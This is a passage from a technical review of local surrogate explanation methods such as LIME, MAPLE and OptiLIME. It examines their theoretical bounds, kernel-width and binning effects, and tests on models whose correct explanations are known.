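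With continuous inputs and a linear black box, the three methods that add noise to the instance pass this test. The other five fail because they return each feature's weight multiplied by its value. If income has a weight of 2 in the model and an applicant's standardised income is 3, they report 6. That is income's contribution to her score, but it varies between applicants even though the model gives income the same weight for everyone. Tests on 100 predictions of a linear model of life expectancy, trained on World Health Organization data, agreed with the algebra for the methods included.

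Some of the variation between local explanations can therefore come from the units in which a method reports its results, even when the black box behaves the same way everywhere.

This also affects how to read the experiment that Han and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem. They used the life-expectancy data (2,938 observations) and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. For each of 100 test inputs, they changed the features that a method ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved. If the ranking is good, the prediction should move little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

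The experiment shows that the choice of test can decide which method performs best, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the weight times the feature's value, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone. Each group of methods did best on the test that matches its own units, and the same would happen with a linear black box. Han and colleagues report consistent results across their models, including linear regression, for which the theorem provides no guarantee.

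### Narrow neighbourhoods and limited data

The no free lunch theorem takes the surrogate as given, but someone has to fit it, and a narrow neighbourhood contains few data points. For methods such as MAPLE, which reuse a fixed set of real data, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting overfitting, using the mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) from the previous section:

$$\mathrm{MNF}_{\text{new data}} \;\le\; \mathrm{MNF}_{\text{fitted data}} + O\bigl(\rho_S\, \hat{\mathcal R}_S(G)\, \ln m\bigr)$$

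The left side is the surrogates' average squared error on new data, and the first term on the right is their error on the m data points used to fit them. The last term limits how much they can overfit. In it, the Rademacher complexity R̂<sub>S</sub>(G) measures how well the simple models can fit random labels, and for linear models it typically falls in proportion to 1/√m. The other factor, ρ<sub>S</sub>, is what Li and colleagues call the disjointedness factor:

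$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\; dx'$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the i-th data point. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, the factor is 1. If none of them overlap, it is √m, which cancels the benefit of having more data.

For a case between these extremes, suppose there are 10,000 data points and each neighbourhood is uniform and covers 1% of the data. Each point in the input space then lies in about 100 neighbourhoods, each with a density 100 times that of a uniform spread over the whole space. The quantity under the root is 100 × 100² / 10,000 = 100, so the factor is 10, on a scale from 1 to 100.

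Multiplying by 1/√m, or 0.01, gives 0.1. This equals 1/√100, where 100 is the number of data points in each neighbourhood. In this case, the bound follows the usual rule that estimates improve with the square root of the sample size, but the sample is only the data near the instance. The bound also gives the same complexity as cutting the input space into 100 separate pieces and fitting a line to each.

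Widening the neighbourhoods lowers the factor but usually raises the fitting error, because each line has to cover more of the black box's curvature. The best width balances the two. The trade-off in the x² example was different, because we could query f without limit and so had no sampling error.

Li and colleagues also bound the black box's own error on new data, this time measured against the true outcomes:

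$$\text{test error} \;\le\; 4\,(\text{training error}) + 2\,\mathrm{MNF}_{\text{new data}} + 4\,\mathrm{MNF}_{\text{fitted data}} + O\bigl(B\rho_S \hat{\mathcal R}_S(G)\ln m\bigr)$$

B is the largest size an output can have. The proof splits the black box's error into its distance from the local surrogates and the surrogates' distance from the truth. It bounds the second part using the complexity of the surrogates, so the bound does not depend on the complexity of the black box. Roughly, a model is less able to overfit if simple surrogates can match it over wide neighbourhoods. If they can match it only over tiny neighbourhoods, the factor approaches √m and the bound becomes useless.

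The constants are large, so the bound guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes. The full version of the bound on explanations has a coefficient of 8B. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the Rademacher complexity is 0.01, the overfitting term in the 1% example is 8 × 10 × 0.01 × 9.2, or about 7.4. Squared error cannot exceed 4 on that scale, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. If the neighbourhoods overlapped completely, the term would be 0.74. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with neighbourhood width than as a guarantee for a particular explanation.

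Li and colleagues used the regression datasets from their overfitting experiment to test whether the trade-off allows a workable compromise in practice. They trained neural networks, scaled the features to a variance of 1, and used Gaussian neighbourhoods with widths ranging from the smallest distance between two examples to half the largest. At some widths, the factor grew only as about m<sup>0.2</sup>, compared with a maximum of m<sup>0.5</sup>, without a sharp rise in the fitting error.

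Ignoring the logarithm, the overfitting term then falls as m<sup>−0.3</sup>. Ten times as much data would halve it, but would cut the term for a single global surrogate by about two thirds. So local surrogates can learn from a shared dataset, though more slowly than a global one. The bound also helps explain the earlier finding that a surrogate fitted to a wider neighbourhood can predict the black box better on new inputs.

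These datasets had few features. Li and colleagues warn that with high-dimensional data such as images, practical neighbourhoods may barely overlap, which makes the bound trivial. The bound also covers only the average over many surrogates, and it requires that the black box and the neighbourhoods be chosen using separate data.

Even with unlimited invented samples, we still have to choose which region a surrogate should fit, as another of their examples shows. Let f(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂², and suppose that x₂ is zero in all real data. The black box then equals x₁ wherever real inputs occur. If we fit a line around the origin using Gaussian noise of variance 1 in both features, the slope for x₁ approaches 1 − β as the number of samples grows. With β = 3, that limit is −2, although the black box rises with a slope of 1 in x₁ at every real input.

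Fitting to real data gives the correct slope of 1 here, but it can also produce a surrogate that relies on a feature the black box ignores. If a third feature always equals x₁ in the data, a surrogate that uses only the third feature fits perfectly. Invented samples would show that changing the third feature alone has no effect on the black box's output. The choice between real data and invented samples depends on whether the user wants to predict the model's output on realistic inputs or to know which features it uses.

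### From fidelity to relevance

The bank's applicant might ask whether other people who match her explanation got the same decision, and a low average error does not directly answer that. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) connects average error to this question. The paper describes inputs by features that are each −1 or +1, such as whether an applicant's income is above some level, and scales the black box's outputs to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w with at most k non-zero entries. It must satisfy w·x = f(x), a condition called anchoring, so it exactly reproduces the prediction it explains.

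In one example, a customer's interest rate is 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to her low debt ratio and +11 to her short credit history, which add up to her actual rate.

Koriche and colleagues then define two errors over random neighbours z:

$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z - f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Bigr]$$

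The relevance error covers only neighbours to which the explanation gives the same score as the instance. For a classifier that outputs −1 or +1, it is the share of those neighbours that the black box labels differently from the instance. If the error is 0.02 for a refused applicant, the black box would accept 2% of the neighbours whose score from the explanation is the same as hers.

Minimising the relevance error exactly is intractable for neural networks, because it combines a search over sets of features with a count over exponentially many inputs. The fidelity error is much easier to estimate from samples. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for any anchored explanation with at most k non-zero weights,

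$$\text{relevance error} \;\le\; (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

In this formula, a larger σ makes the neighbourhood more local, the opposite of LIME's kernel width. Each feature of a neighbour independently keeps the instance's value with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−σ</sup>). At σ = 0, that probability is 50%, so every combination of features is equally likely. At σ = 3, it is about 95%.

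The proof relies on anchoring, which makes w·x equal f(x). If a neighbour z has the same score as the instance x, then w·z also equals f(x), so the squared difference between f(z) and f(x) is the surrogate's squared error at z. Such neighbours therefore have the same loss under both definitions, and the fidelity error is at least the relevance error multiplied by the probability of drawing one. A neighbour that keeps all k features used in the explanation always has the same score, so this probability is at least (1 + e<sup>−σ</sup>)<sup>−k</sup>. Dividing the fidelity error by this minimum probability gives the bound on the relevance error.

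| σ, for k = 5 | Chance that a neighbour keeps all five features | Largest ratio of relevance error to fidelity error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 32 |
| 1 | 21% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.27 |

A good fit is a much stronger guarantee of relevance in a small neighbourhood (σ = 3) than over all possible inputs (σ = 0). A fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error below 0.026 at σ = 3, but only below 0.64 at σ = 0.

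Part of this improvement comes from leaving inputs out. With 20 features and σ = 3, about 38% of the neighbours are exact copies of the instance, and the guarantee limits the error only under this distribution of neighbours, not under a wider one.

The bound also holds in only one direction. An explanation that fits badly on neighbours with different scores can have a high fidelity error but a low relevance error. Minimising the fidelity error can therefore miss an explanation that would have served the applicant well.

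### Why the sampling cost of locality depends on the algorithm

Koriche and colleagues give two ways to minimise the fidelity error on a sample, and locality affects them differently. The first, mixed-integer programming, searches over sets of features and can prove that it has found the best weights. The second, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, keeps k of them, and restores the anchoring condition.

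For the exact method, the number of samples the proof requires does not depend on σ. The proof requires only that the average loss on the sample be close to the true average for every permitted set of weights. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, so the loss has the same upper limit however small the neighbourhood is. The required number is still large, at about 2.9 million samples for k = 5, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, though far fewer suffice in practice.

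The thresholding method needs more samples as σ rises, because its proof depends on the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their best values. When σ is large, almost every neighbour has the same features as the instance, so many different weights give nearly the same predictions and the loss is almost flat. Each feature has variance 1/cosh²(σ/2), and the number of samples needed to estimate the curvature grows with the inverse square of this variance. That number is about 1.6 times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0, 5.7 times as large at σ = 2 and 31 times as large at σ = 3. Koriche and colleagues note that a sharper analysis could reduce this growth.

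The same loss of variation makes LIME's coefficients vanish when its kernel is very narrow. The exact method is still partly affected, because its guarantee covers the error rather than the individual weights. If several sets of weights fit a very local sample almost equally well, all of them can satisfy the bound, and the applicant could be given different reasons depending on which set is used.

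The exact method's drawback is its computing time. With a 120-second limit, it proved its answer optimal on every task with up to 69 features, but on only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. Thresholding took less than 0.15 seconds on average for every dataset, although it ran on a graphics processor and the exact method did not. Thresholding's fidelity error was never more than 6% above the exact method's.

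### Anchored explanations compared with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues compared their methods with LIME and MAPLE by explaining neural networks trained on 16 public datasets. They explained ten predictions per dataset, with 5,000 samples each, σ = 1 and a limit of five non-zero weights. The table gives the average fidelity error for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Binary features | Exact method | Thresholding | LIME | MAPLE |
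|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.199 |
| Adult (income) | 42 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
| Nomao (matching place records) | 149 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

LIME often has a lower error than the anchored methods, but it did not exactly reproduce the black box's prediction in any of the 160 tasks. Its average gap at the instance ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap exceeded 1, which is half the distance between the two labels, so it was large enough to put the surrogate on the wrong side of zero. MAPLE missed the prediction in 84% of tasks and does not limit the number of weights. It used 598 on average on Cancer Drug Response, so its low error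 there comes from an explanation too long for anyone to read.

LIME's advantage over the exact method correlated strongly with its gap at the instance (r = 0.92). Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME gains this advantage by dropping the anchoring condition rather than by finding better weights under the same rules. This follows from the definitions when the exact method finishes its search, because no explanation within the rules can then have a lower error.

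Anchoring a line so that it is exact at the instance can make it less accurate on average, even within one small neighbourhood. For example, the best line for x² on [0.4, 0.6] gives 0.2533 at x = 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25, because it sits slightly high in the middle to fit better at the ends. The best line through the correct value is the tangent, and its mean squared error is 2.25 times as large (h⁴/5 instead of 4h⁴/45, where h is half the interval's width).

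Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the applicant needs. Koriche and colleagues report that both their methods had consistently lower relevance error than LIME as they varied the number of weights, the locality and the sample size. Their framework is designed to improve relevance, so the comparison uses their own criterion, but that criterion is also close to what the applicant would want to know.

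Their theorem does not explain the result for classifiers at σ = 1. The exact method's average fidelity errors on the eight classification datasets ranged from 0.104 to 0.224. Multiplying these by 4.8 gives upper limits on the relevance error of about 0.5 to 1.07. A relevance error of 0.5 would mean that half the people who match an applicant's explanation got the opposite decision.

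## Tests on models whose local behaviour is known

Researchers check a surrogate's explanation, as well as its fit, by using black-box models so simple that the correct explanation is known in advance. If the bank's model were 2 × income − 3 × debt, an extra unit of income would add 2 to every applicant's score, so an explanation with a negative coefficient for income would be wrong however well it fitted. The recall tests that Ribeiro and colleagues ran on LIME, and Gaudel and colleagues on s-LIME, check only which features an explanation lists. The tests in this section also check the sign and size of a coefficient, or the direction of a decision boundary.

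### LIME's coefficients for a linear black box

A linear black box is the easiest case, since its slopes are the same everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients that a version of LIME gives for one when the number of samples is large. Their version uses quartiles as the default software does, but it draws samples from a single normal distribution around the average of the data and weights each one by exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the ordinary distance to the instance. The coefficient for feature j is then

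$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[e^{-(q_+-m_j)^2/2s^2} - e^{-(q_--m_j)^2/2s^2}\right].$$

Here a<sub>j</sub> is the black box's slope, q<sub>−</sub> and q<sub>+</sub> are the edges of the instance's quartile, and α<sub>j</sub> is the share of the total weight inside that quartile. The weighted samples behave like draws from a normal distribution with mean m<sub>j</sub> and standard deviation s. If the features are standardised, m<sub>j</sub> = x<sub>j</sub>/(1 + σ²) and s² = σ²/(1 + σ²). The mean then lies between the average of the data and the instance, and a narrower kernel moves it towards the instance.

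The formula is simpler than it looks. The program samples each feature independently, so the other features have the same average inside and outside the quartile. The coefficient is therefore the slope multiplied by a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(\text{average of feature } j \text{ inside the quartile} - \text{average outside it}\bigr).$$

For a normal distribution, the first average is m<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>/α<sub>j</sub> and the second is m<sub>j</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>/(1 − α<sub>j</sub>). Subtracting them gives the formula.

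Garreau and von Luxburg describe the coefficients as proportional to the gradient because the slope a<sub>j</sub> enters only as a multiplier. Doubling it doubles the coefficient, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But the slope is multiplied by a factor that depends on where the instance lies in its quartile, and this factor differs from feature to feature. In one test, the black box was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that it ignored. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients for the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1. A reader would think the first feature matters almost three times as much as the second, although their slopes are equal in size.

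An important feature can also disappear. The bracket in the formula is zero when m<sub>j</sub> is exactly halfway between the quartile's edges, because the normal curve then has the same height at both. With standardised features, this happens when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2x_j - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+},$$

provided that the right side is positive, which means that the instance is farther from the average than its quartile's midpoint is. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53 in the test above, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero. The first feature kept a non-zero coefficient, so the kernel was not so narrow that everything vanished.

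Suppose an applicant's income is 0.5 standard deviations above average. Her quartile runs from 0 to 0.674, and the critical width is 0.69. If the black box's true slope for income is 1, the formula gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | Very wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for income | −0.27 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Below the critical width, the coefficient has the wrong sign. A narrow kernel gives most of its weight to incomes near 0.5, so the samples outside the quartile that carry weight are mostly those just above 0.674. Samples inside the quartile have lower incomes and lower scores than these. The coefficient correctly compares the quartile with its surroundings, but it will mislead an applicant who reads it as the effect of income. Narrowing the kernel further makes this worse, even though the black box behaves identically everywhere.

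The surrogate does not match the black box's output at the instance either. For a linear black box, the surrogate returns the black box's output at the weighted average of the samples in the instance's quartiles. In the income example with a width of 1, that average is 0.33 rather than 0.5, and drawing more samples does not remove the difference.

### The default software, bins and trees

LIME's default software measures distance by counting the features whose quartile differs from that of the point being explained, instead of using ordinary distances. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the kernel width then has no effect on the coefficients for a linear black box. For each feature, the quartiles that do not contain the point all get the same weight as one another, whatever the width, so the comparison between the point's quartile and the others stays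 the same. The previous example used ordinary distances, and changing the width in the default software cannot cause the same cancellation in a linear model.

They can cause it by changing the number of bins. The default coefficient is the slope times the average sampled value in the instance's bin, minus the slope times the average over the other bins. For data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and a true slope of 1, this gives:

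| Number of bins | Coefficient in each bin, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 4 | −10, −3.3, 3.3, 10 |
| 5 | −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 |

An instance at x = 1 gets a coefficient of 3.3 with four bins, but with five bins the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. The sign in the table also changes from one bin to the next. Two applicants with incomes just below and just above the middle of the range would see opposite signs for income, though the model treats income the same way for both.

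The kernel width matters again when the black box is non-linear. For a smooth regression model trained on wine data, one of the four plotted coefficients changes sign as the width grows. The researchers recommend a wide kernel to avoid such changes, and they consider the default wide enough. A wider kernel makes the coefficients steadier but somewhat less local, because it moves them towards averages over the whole feature space.

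With decision trees, the problem is different, because LIME can give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that has no local effect. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt. It outputs 1 for applicants with income in the third quartile and debt in the lowest, and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with income in the third quartile and debt in the highest, the output is 0 at any income, so the correct local effect of income is zero. With the default width for two features, about 22% of the weight falls in the lowest debt quartile. The model therefore outputs 1 for 22% by weight of the samples in her income quartile, and for none of the samples outside it. LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for applicants whose output is 1.

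Her debt could be in the second quartile or the fourth without changing this result, because either counts as one mismatch. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact in a tree trained on a function that was flat except for one bump. The first feature still got a high coefficient at two points that were far from the bump but lined up with it on that feature. They expect the effect to be less visible with many features, because two regions are less likely to line up. They suggest a distance based on the raw values as a partial remedy.

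These results extend to random forests. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each, and a forest averages its trees, so the forest's coefficients are the average of the trees' coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, for any black-box model with bounded outputs, a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the applicant's explanation can still give weight to features that affect the model's predictions only for other people.

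### LIME on the half-moons data

LIME can describe the wrong region for reasons other than binning. Laugel and colleagues tested it on the half-moons data, an artificial set of 1,000 points with two features, whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest that separated the classes well, with an AUC of 0.93 on held-out points. Because the data has only two features, they could draw the forest's decision boundary and compare its direction with that of each surrogate. The surrogates' boundaries are straight lines in the raw features, so the researchers seem to have switched off LIME's quartile binning.

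They used LIME with its default settings to explain the forest's predictions at three points in different parts of the plane, then drew the line on which each surrogate gives a probability of 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes and followed the overall division between the two crescents, although the forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each point. The boundary was much steeper than LIME's line near all three points, and the stretch nearest one of them sloped down while LIME's line sloped up.

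The default kernel is wide enough to explain this. For two features its width is 1.06, so if the features are standardised, a sample one standard deviation from the instance has a weight of 0.64. Most of the data then influences every surrogate.

Label agreement around the three points was also clearly worse in small circles than in large ones, although a local explanation should agree better close to its point. Across the test set, agreement was poor mainly where the forest's boundary turns away from the overall division between the classes. Elsewhere a line fitted to the whole dataset also works locally, so whether LIME fails depends on where the instance is.

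### Sampling around the nearest decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues propose to change where the samples come from. Their method, Local Surrogate, works as follows:

1. Generate points in a growing sphere around the instance until the black box gives one of them the other label.
2. Take the closest such point as the centre of a new sphere.
3. Draw samples uniformly inside the new sphere and label them with the black box.
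4. Fit the surrogate to those samples.

The samples are likely to include both classes, whereas samples drawn around the instance may not, because everyone near a clearly refused applicant may also be refused. For a randomly chosen half-moons instance, default LIME drew an almost horizontal boundary. Narrowing the kernel width to 0.5 tilted it somewhat towards the forest's boundary. Local Surrogate drew a much steeper line, close to the direction of the forest's boundary at that point.

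The researchers then compared the methods on half-moons and four public datasets, for which they trained forests of 200 trees. For each dataset, they chose the narrower kernel that performed best. The table gives the average AUC near the test instances.

| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
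| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues report a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range is correct only for default LIME. The gain over the version with the narrower kernel is 0.01 to 0.15. On half-moons, narrowing the kernel achieves almost all of the improvement over default LIME. On the real datasets it adds at most 0.03, and on the tennis data it lowers the score, which is surprising because the width was chosen for its performance. One likely reason for the difference is the number of features. In two dimensions, samples drawn from the whole dataset include many near the instance, and a narrow kernel can pick them out. With many features, hardly any samples are close enough for the kernel to select.

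The paper gives two radii for these scores. The radius is 0.05 in the table's caption, meaning 5% of the distance from the instance to the farthest data point, but 0.2 in the text on half-moons. It is also 0.05 in the text on the four real datasets, so perhaps only the half-moons row used the larger circle. That would make the half-moons row hard to compare with the others, because agreement changes with the radius.

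Small spheres are also a problem because the AUC is undefined when a sphere misses the boundary, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small to reach it. If the averages leave out those instances, they describe only instances close to the boundary. For these, a sphere around the boundary and a sphere around the instance largely overlap, which would favour the new method.

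The scores also vary widely between instances, which the averages don't show. On the credit data, default LIME's scores averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so for many customers the surrogate probably ranked nearby points worse than chance. Local Surrogate's standard deviation was 0.12.

Only the half-moons part of the study compares explanations with a known answer. Nobody can draw the boundary of a 200-tree forest with dozens of features, so the other four rows contain ordinary fidelity scores.

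### Is a boundary-centred surrogate still an explanation of the instance?

The nearest boundary may be some way from the applicant, and the model may behave differently there. Suppose the bank's model works as follows, with income and credit history both standardised and a cut-off of 0.5:

$$f = 0.2 + 0.1 \times \text{income} + 0.5 \times [\text{history} > 1]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An applicant with average income and history has a probability of 0.2. In a small neighbourhood around her, income has a slope of 0.1 and history has no effect. The nearest boundary is at a history of 1, and around that point the decision depends on history alone. An instance-centred surrogate would give weight to income and a boundary-centred one to history, and both would be correct.

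She needs the first if she wants to know how the model's estimate responds to small changes in her circumstances. The second is more useful if she wants to know what would get her the loan, because if only her income changed, it would have to reach three standard deviations above average. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue that this is a general problem. They say local surrogate methods share a procedure but pursue different objectives and extract different information from the black box, so their explanations are generally not comparable. Laugel and Renard also worked on the half-moons study.

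Laugel and colleagues partly answer the objection by scoring every method in a sphere centred on the instance. Their surrogate did better there even though it was fitted elsewhere. But the score counts only labels, whereas LIME fits probabilities. LIME could have every slope right near the applicant in the example above and still score badly in a sphere large enough to include the boundary. The study therefore supports boundary-centred sampling for locating decision boundaries, but does not show that LIME describes the probabilities less accurately.

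Unlike LIME, Local Surrogate samples within a small region and centres that region on the boundary. The study did not include a method that samples within a small region around the instance, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from each change. A black box that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, has no boundary to centre on, so only the first change is possible.

### Simulations with known slopes

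In a chapter written at LMU Munich, Kopper generated data from functions with known slopes, trained a black-box model on each dataset and compared LIME's coefficients with the true slopes over a range of kernel widths. He left the features unbinned, so the coefficients can be read as slopes and the quartile effects described above do not arise.

| Function | True slopes | Kernel widths that recovered them |
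|---|---|---|
| A wave in one feature, plus a noise feature | Change along the wave | 0.05 and 0.1 of the seven he compared |
| Linear in three features | 4, −3 and 5 everywhere | All except very small ones |
| One kink | x₁: 5 below x₁ = 5, then 0; others −4 and 3 | About 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Two kinks | x₂: −4, then 3, then −3; others 5 and 3 | A narrower range |

For the wave, the black box was a random forest. Widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave lines that described the whole curve, while 0.25 and 0.3 gave intermediate results. The black box was a linear regression for the linear function and MARS for the kinked functions. MARS joins straight segments and can in principle reproduce the kinked functions exactly. Kopper reports that random forests gave similar but less clear results.

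The function with one kink shows the trade-off most clearly. With a wide kernel, the coefficient for x₁ approached 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, which is wrong for every instance. With a width below 0.1, the coefficients varied greatly across 100 repetitions. Kopper concludes that the best choice is the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients.

No single width suited all instances, even for this simple function, because the upper end of the good range varied between them. A short calculation shows why. If samples are spread evenly and their weights follow a normal curve around the instance with standard deviation s, the fitted slope is the average slope under that curve. For an instance at distance δ below the kink, that is

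$$5 \times \Phi(\delta/s),$$

where Φ(δ/s) is the share of the curve that lies on the instance's side. The slope is within 5% of the correct value only if s is less than about 0.6δ. At a distance of 1 from the kink, s can be as large as 0.6, but at a distance of 0.1 it must be below 0.06. Kopper chose instances well away from the kink. Those close to it may have no width that is both accurate and stable, and the more kinks a function has, the more such instances there will be.

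The linear case shows that the lower end of the range has a different cause. The program fits the surrogate to the black box's predictions, and a linear regression's predictions contain no noise, so Kopper's suggestion that a very small width may fit noise does not explain the failure here. Plain least squares would recover the slopes at any width, given a few samples with usable weights. The failure therefore comes from the fitting procedure, probably from the penalty on large coefficients or from rounding when nearly all weights are close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that LIME's penalty starts to matter at small widths. If this is the cause, sampling near the instance or weakening the penalty should make smaller widths usable. Neither would help at the upper end, where the limit depends on the black box's shape.

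The true slopes in these simulations are those of the function that generated the data. Kopper checked that his black boxes predicted well, but a model that predicts well can still have the wrong slope at a particular point, as a random forest does wherever its output is flat. The exact analyses avoid this problem because they specify the black box itself.

### From small models to large ones

Explanation methods are tested on simple black boxes because a method that fails on them deserves little trust on complicated ones. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) make this concern the central question of *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. Garreau and von Luxburg guess, but do not show, that the flaws they found for linear models only get worse for complicated ones. Success on a simple model also does not guarantee success on a large one.

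The text and image versions of LIME, which people use on large neural networks, also differ from the tabular version. They have no bins, and they make every sample by removing parts of the instance. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) derives the text version's coefficients for simple models. One of these models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words high coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero, as the formula predicts.

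LIME passed this test by the usual standard. Yet if a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. For a long review and a very wide kernel, the formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7 and each of the other two words about 0.2, but these values describe reviews with many words missing. Whether they are right depends on which neighbourhood the reader has in mind, and knowing the model fully does not determine which one to use.

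Garreau and Mardaoui studied an image detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the shape extends over p of LIME's image patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2<sup>p−1</sup>, because it changes the output only when all the others are present. With four patches, each gets about 0.125, although blanking out any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Since we know how the detector works, we can tell that these small coefficients belong to essential patches. In a large network, a coefficient of 0.125 could equally well mean that the patch has a weak effect of its own.

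The theorems also guarantee very little at the settings people use. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle near their formula once there are enough samples. The number required grows with the ninth power of the count of distinct words and with exp(10/σ²), where σ is the width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 10<sup>69</sup>, while the software draws 5,000 samples. Their experiments still agree with the formula, so the requirement is far higher than necessary for the small models they tried. Neither the theorem nor those experiments show whether 5,000 samples are enough for a large language model and a long document.

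Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can compute its exact gradient at an instance, even if the network is very large. But the gradient gives the correct coefficients only for an extremely small neighbourhood. Over any wider region, the correct coefficients depend on how often the network's slopes change there, which can't be estimated from simulations with one or two kinks.

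## Experiments that vary the kernel width on real data

For a model trained on real data, nobody knows the correct local coefficients, but researchers can still vary LIME's kernel width and try to explain how the coefficients and the fit change. Two studies seem to contradict each other about narrow kernels. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, report that narrower kernels give a higher R-squared but lower stability. Gaudel and colleagues found that a very narrow kernel can return an explanation in which every coefficient is zero.

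Both results can be right, because they come from black boxes with different shapes and different numbers of features. A small penalty in LIME's regression can also ruin a fit made with a narrow kernel.

### OptiLIME's trade-off between fit and stability

Most of the evidence in *OptiLIME* comes from a toy dataset with one feature. Visani and colleagues generated 100 points from y = x·sin(x) + 10 for x between 0 and 10, kept 20 of them at random, and fitted a degree-five polynomial as the black box. They then ran LIME on each point over a range of kernel widths. They measured stability with the Coefficients Stability Index from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), which tests whether a feature's coefficients from repeated runs are statistically equal. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more stable coefficients.

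R-squared fell and the index rose at all 20 points, apart from random variation between runs. Visani and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each relationship, with average errors of only 0.005 for R-squared and 0.026 for the index. The growth rates closest to zero were −10.78 for R-squared and 7.20 for the index, so neither trend was flat or reversed at any point.

They use Taylor's theorem to explain the fall in R-squared, but the theorem limits the error rather than R-squared. At a turning point of their polynomial, R-squared would approach 0 as the kernel narrowed, much as it stays at 0 at the bottom of the curve x².

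OptiLIME turns these trends into a rule for choosing the width. The user requests a value of R-squared, and the program looks for the widest kernel that reaches it, because a wider kernel gives more stable coefficients. To find that width, the program maximises

$$l(kw) = \tilde R^2 - \bigl|\,R^2(kw) - \tilde R^2\,\bigr|$$

where kw is the kernel width and R̃² is the requested value. If the user asks for 0.9, a width with an R-squared of 0.95 scores 0.85, as does a width with an R-squared of 0.85. The score peaks where R-squared is exactly 0.9, which happened at a width of about 0.3 for one point of the toy dataset. If R-squared first rose and then fell, there would be two such peaks, and the program might return the narrower and less stable one.

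Visani and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict the risk of death over twenty years, using NHANES I, an American health survey with 79 clinical features for 14,407 people. They then explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people, with a requested R-squared of 0.9. In the explanations, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel and was less stable. The researchers suggest this is probably because the model is more non-linear around that person. Since the two kernels differed in width, some of the difference between the age coefficients may come from the width rather than the model.

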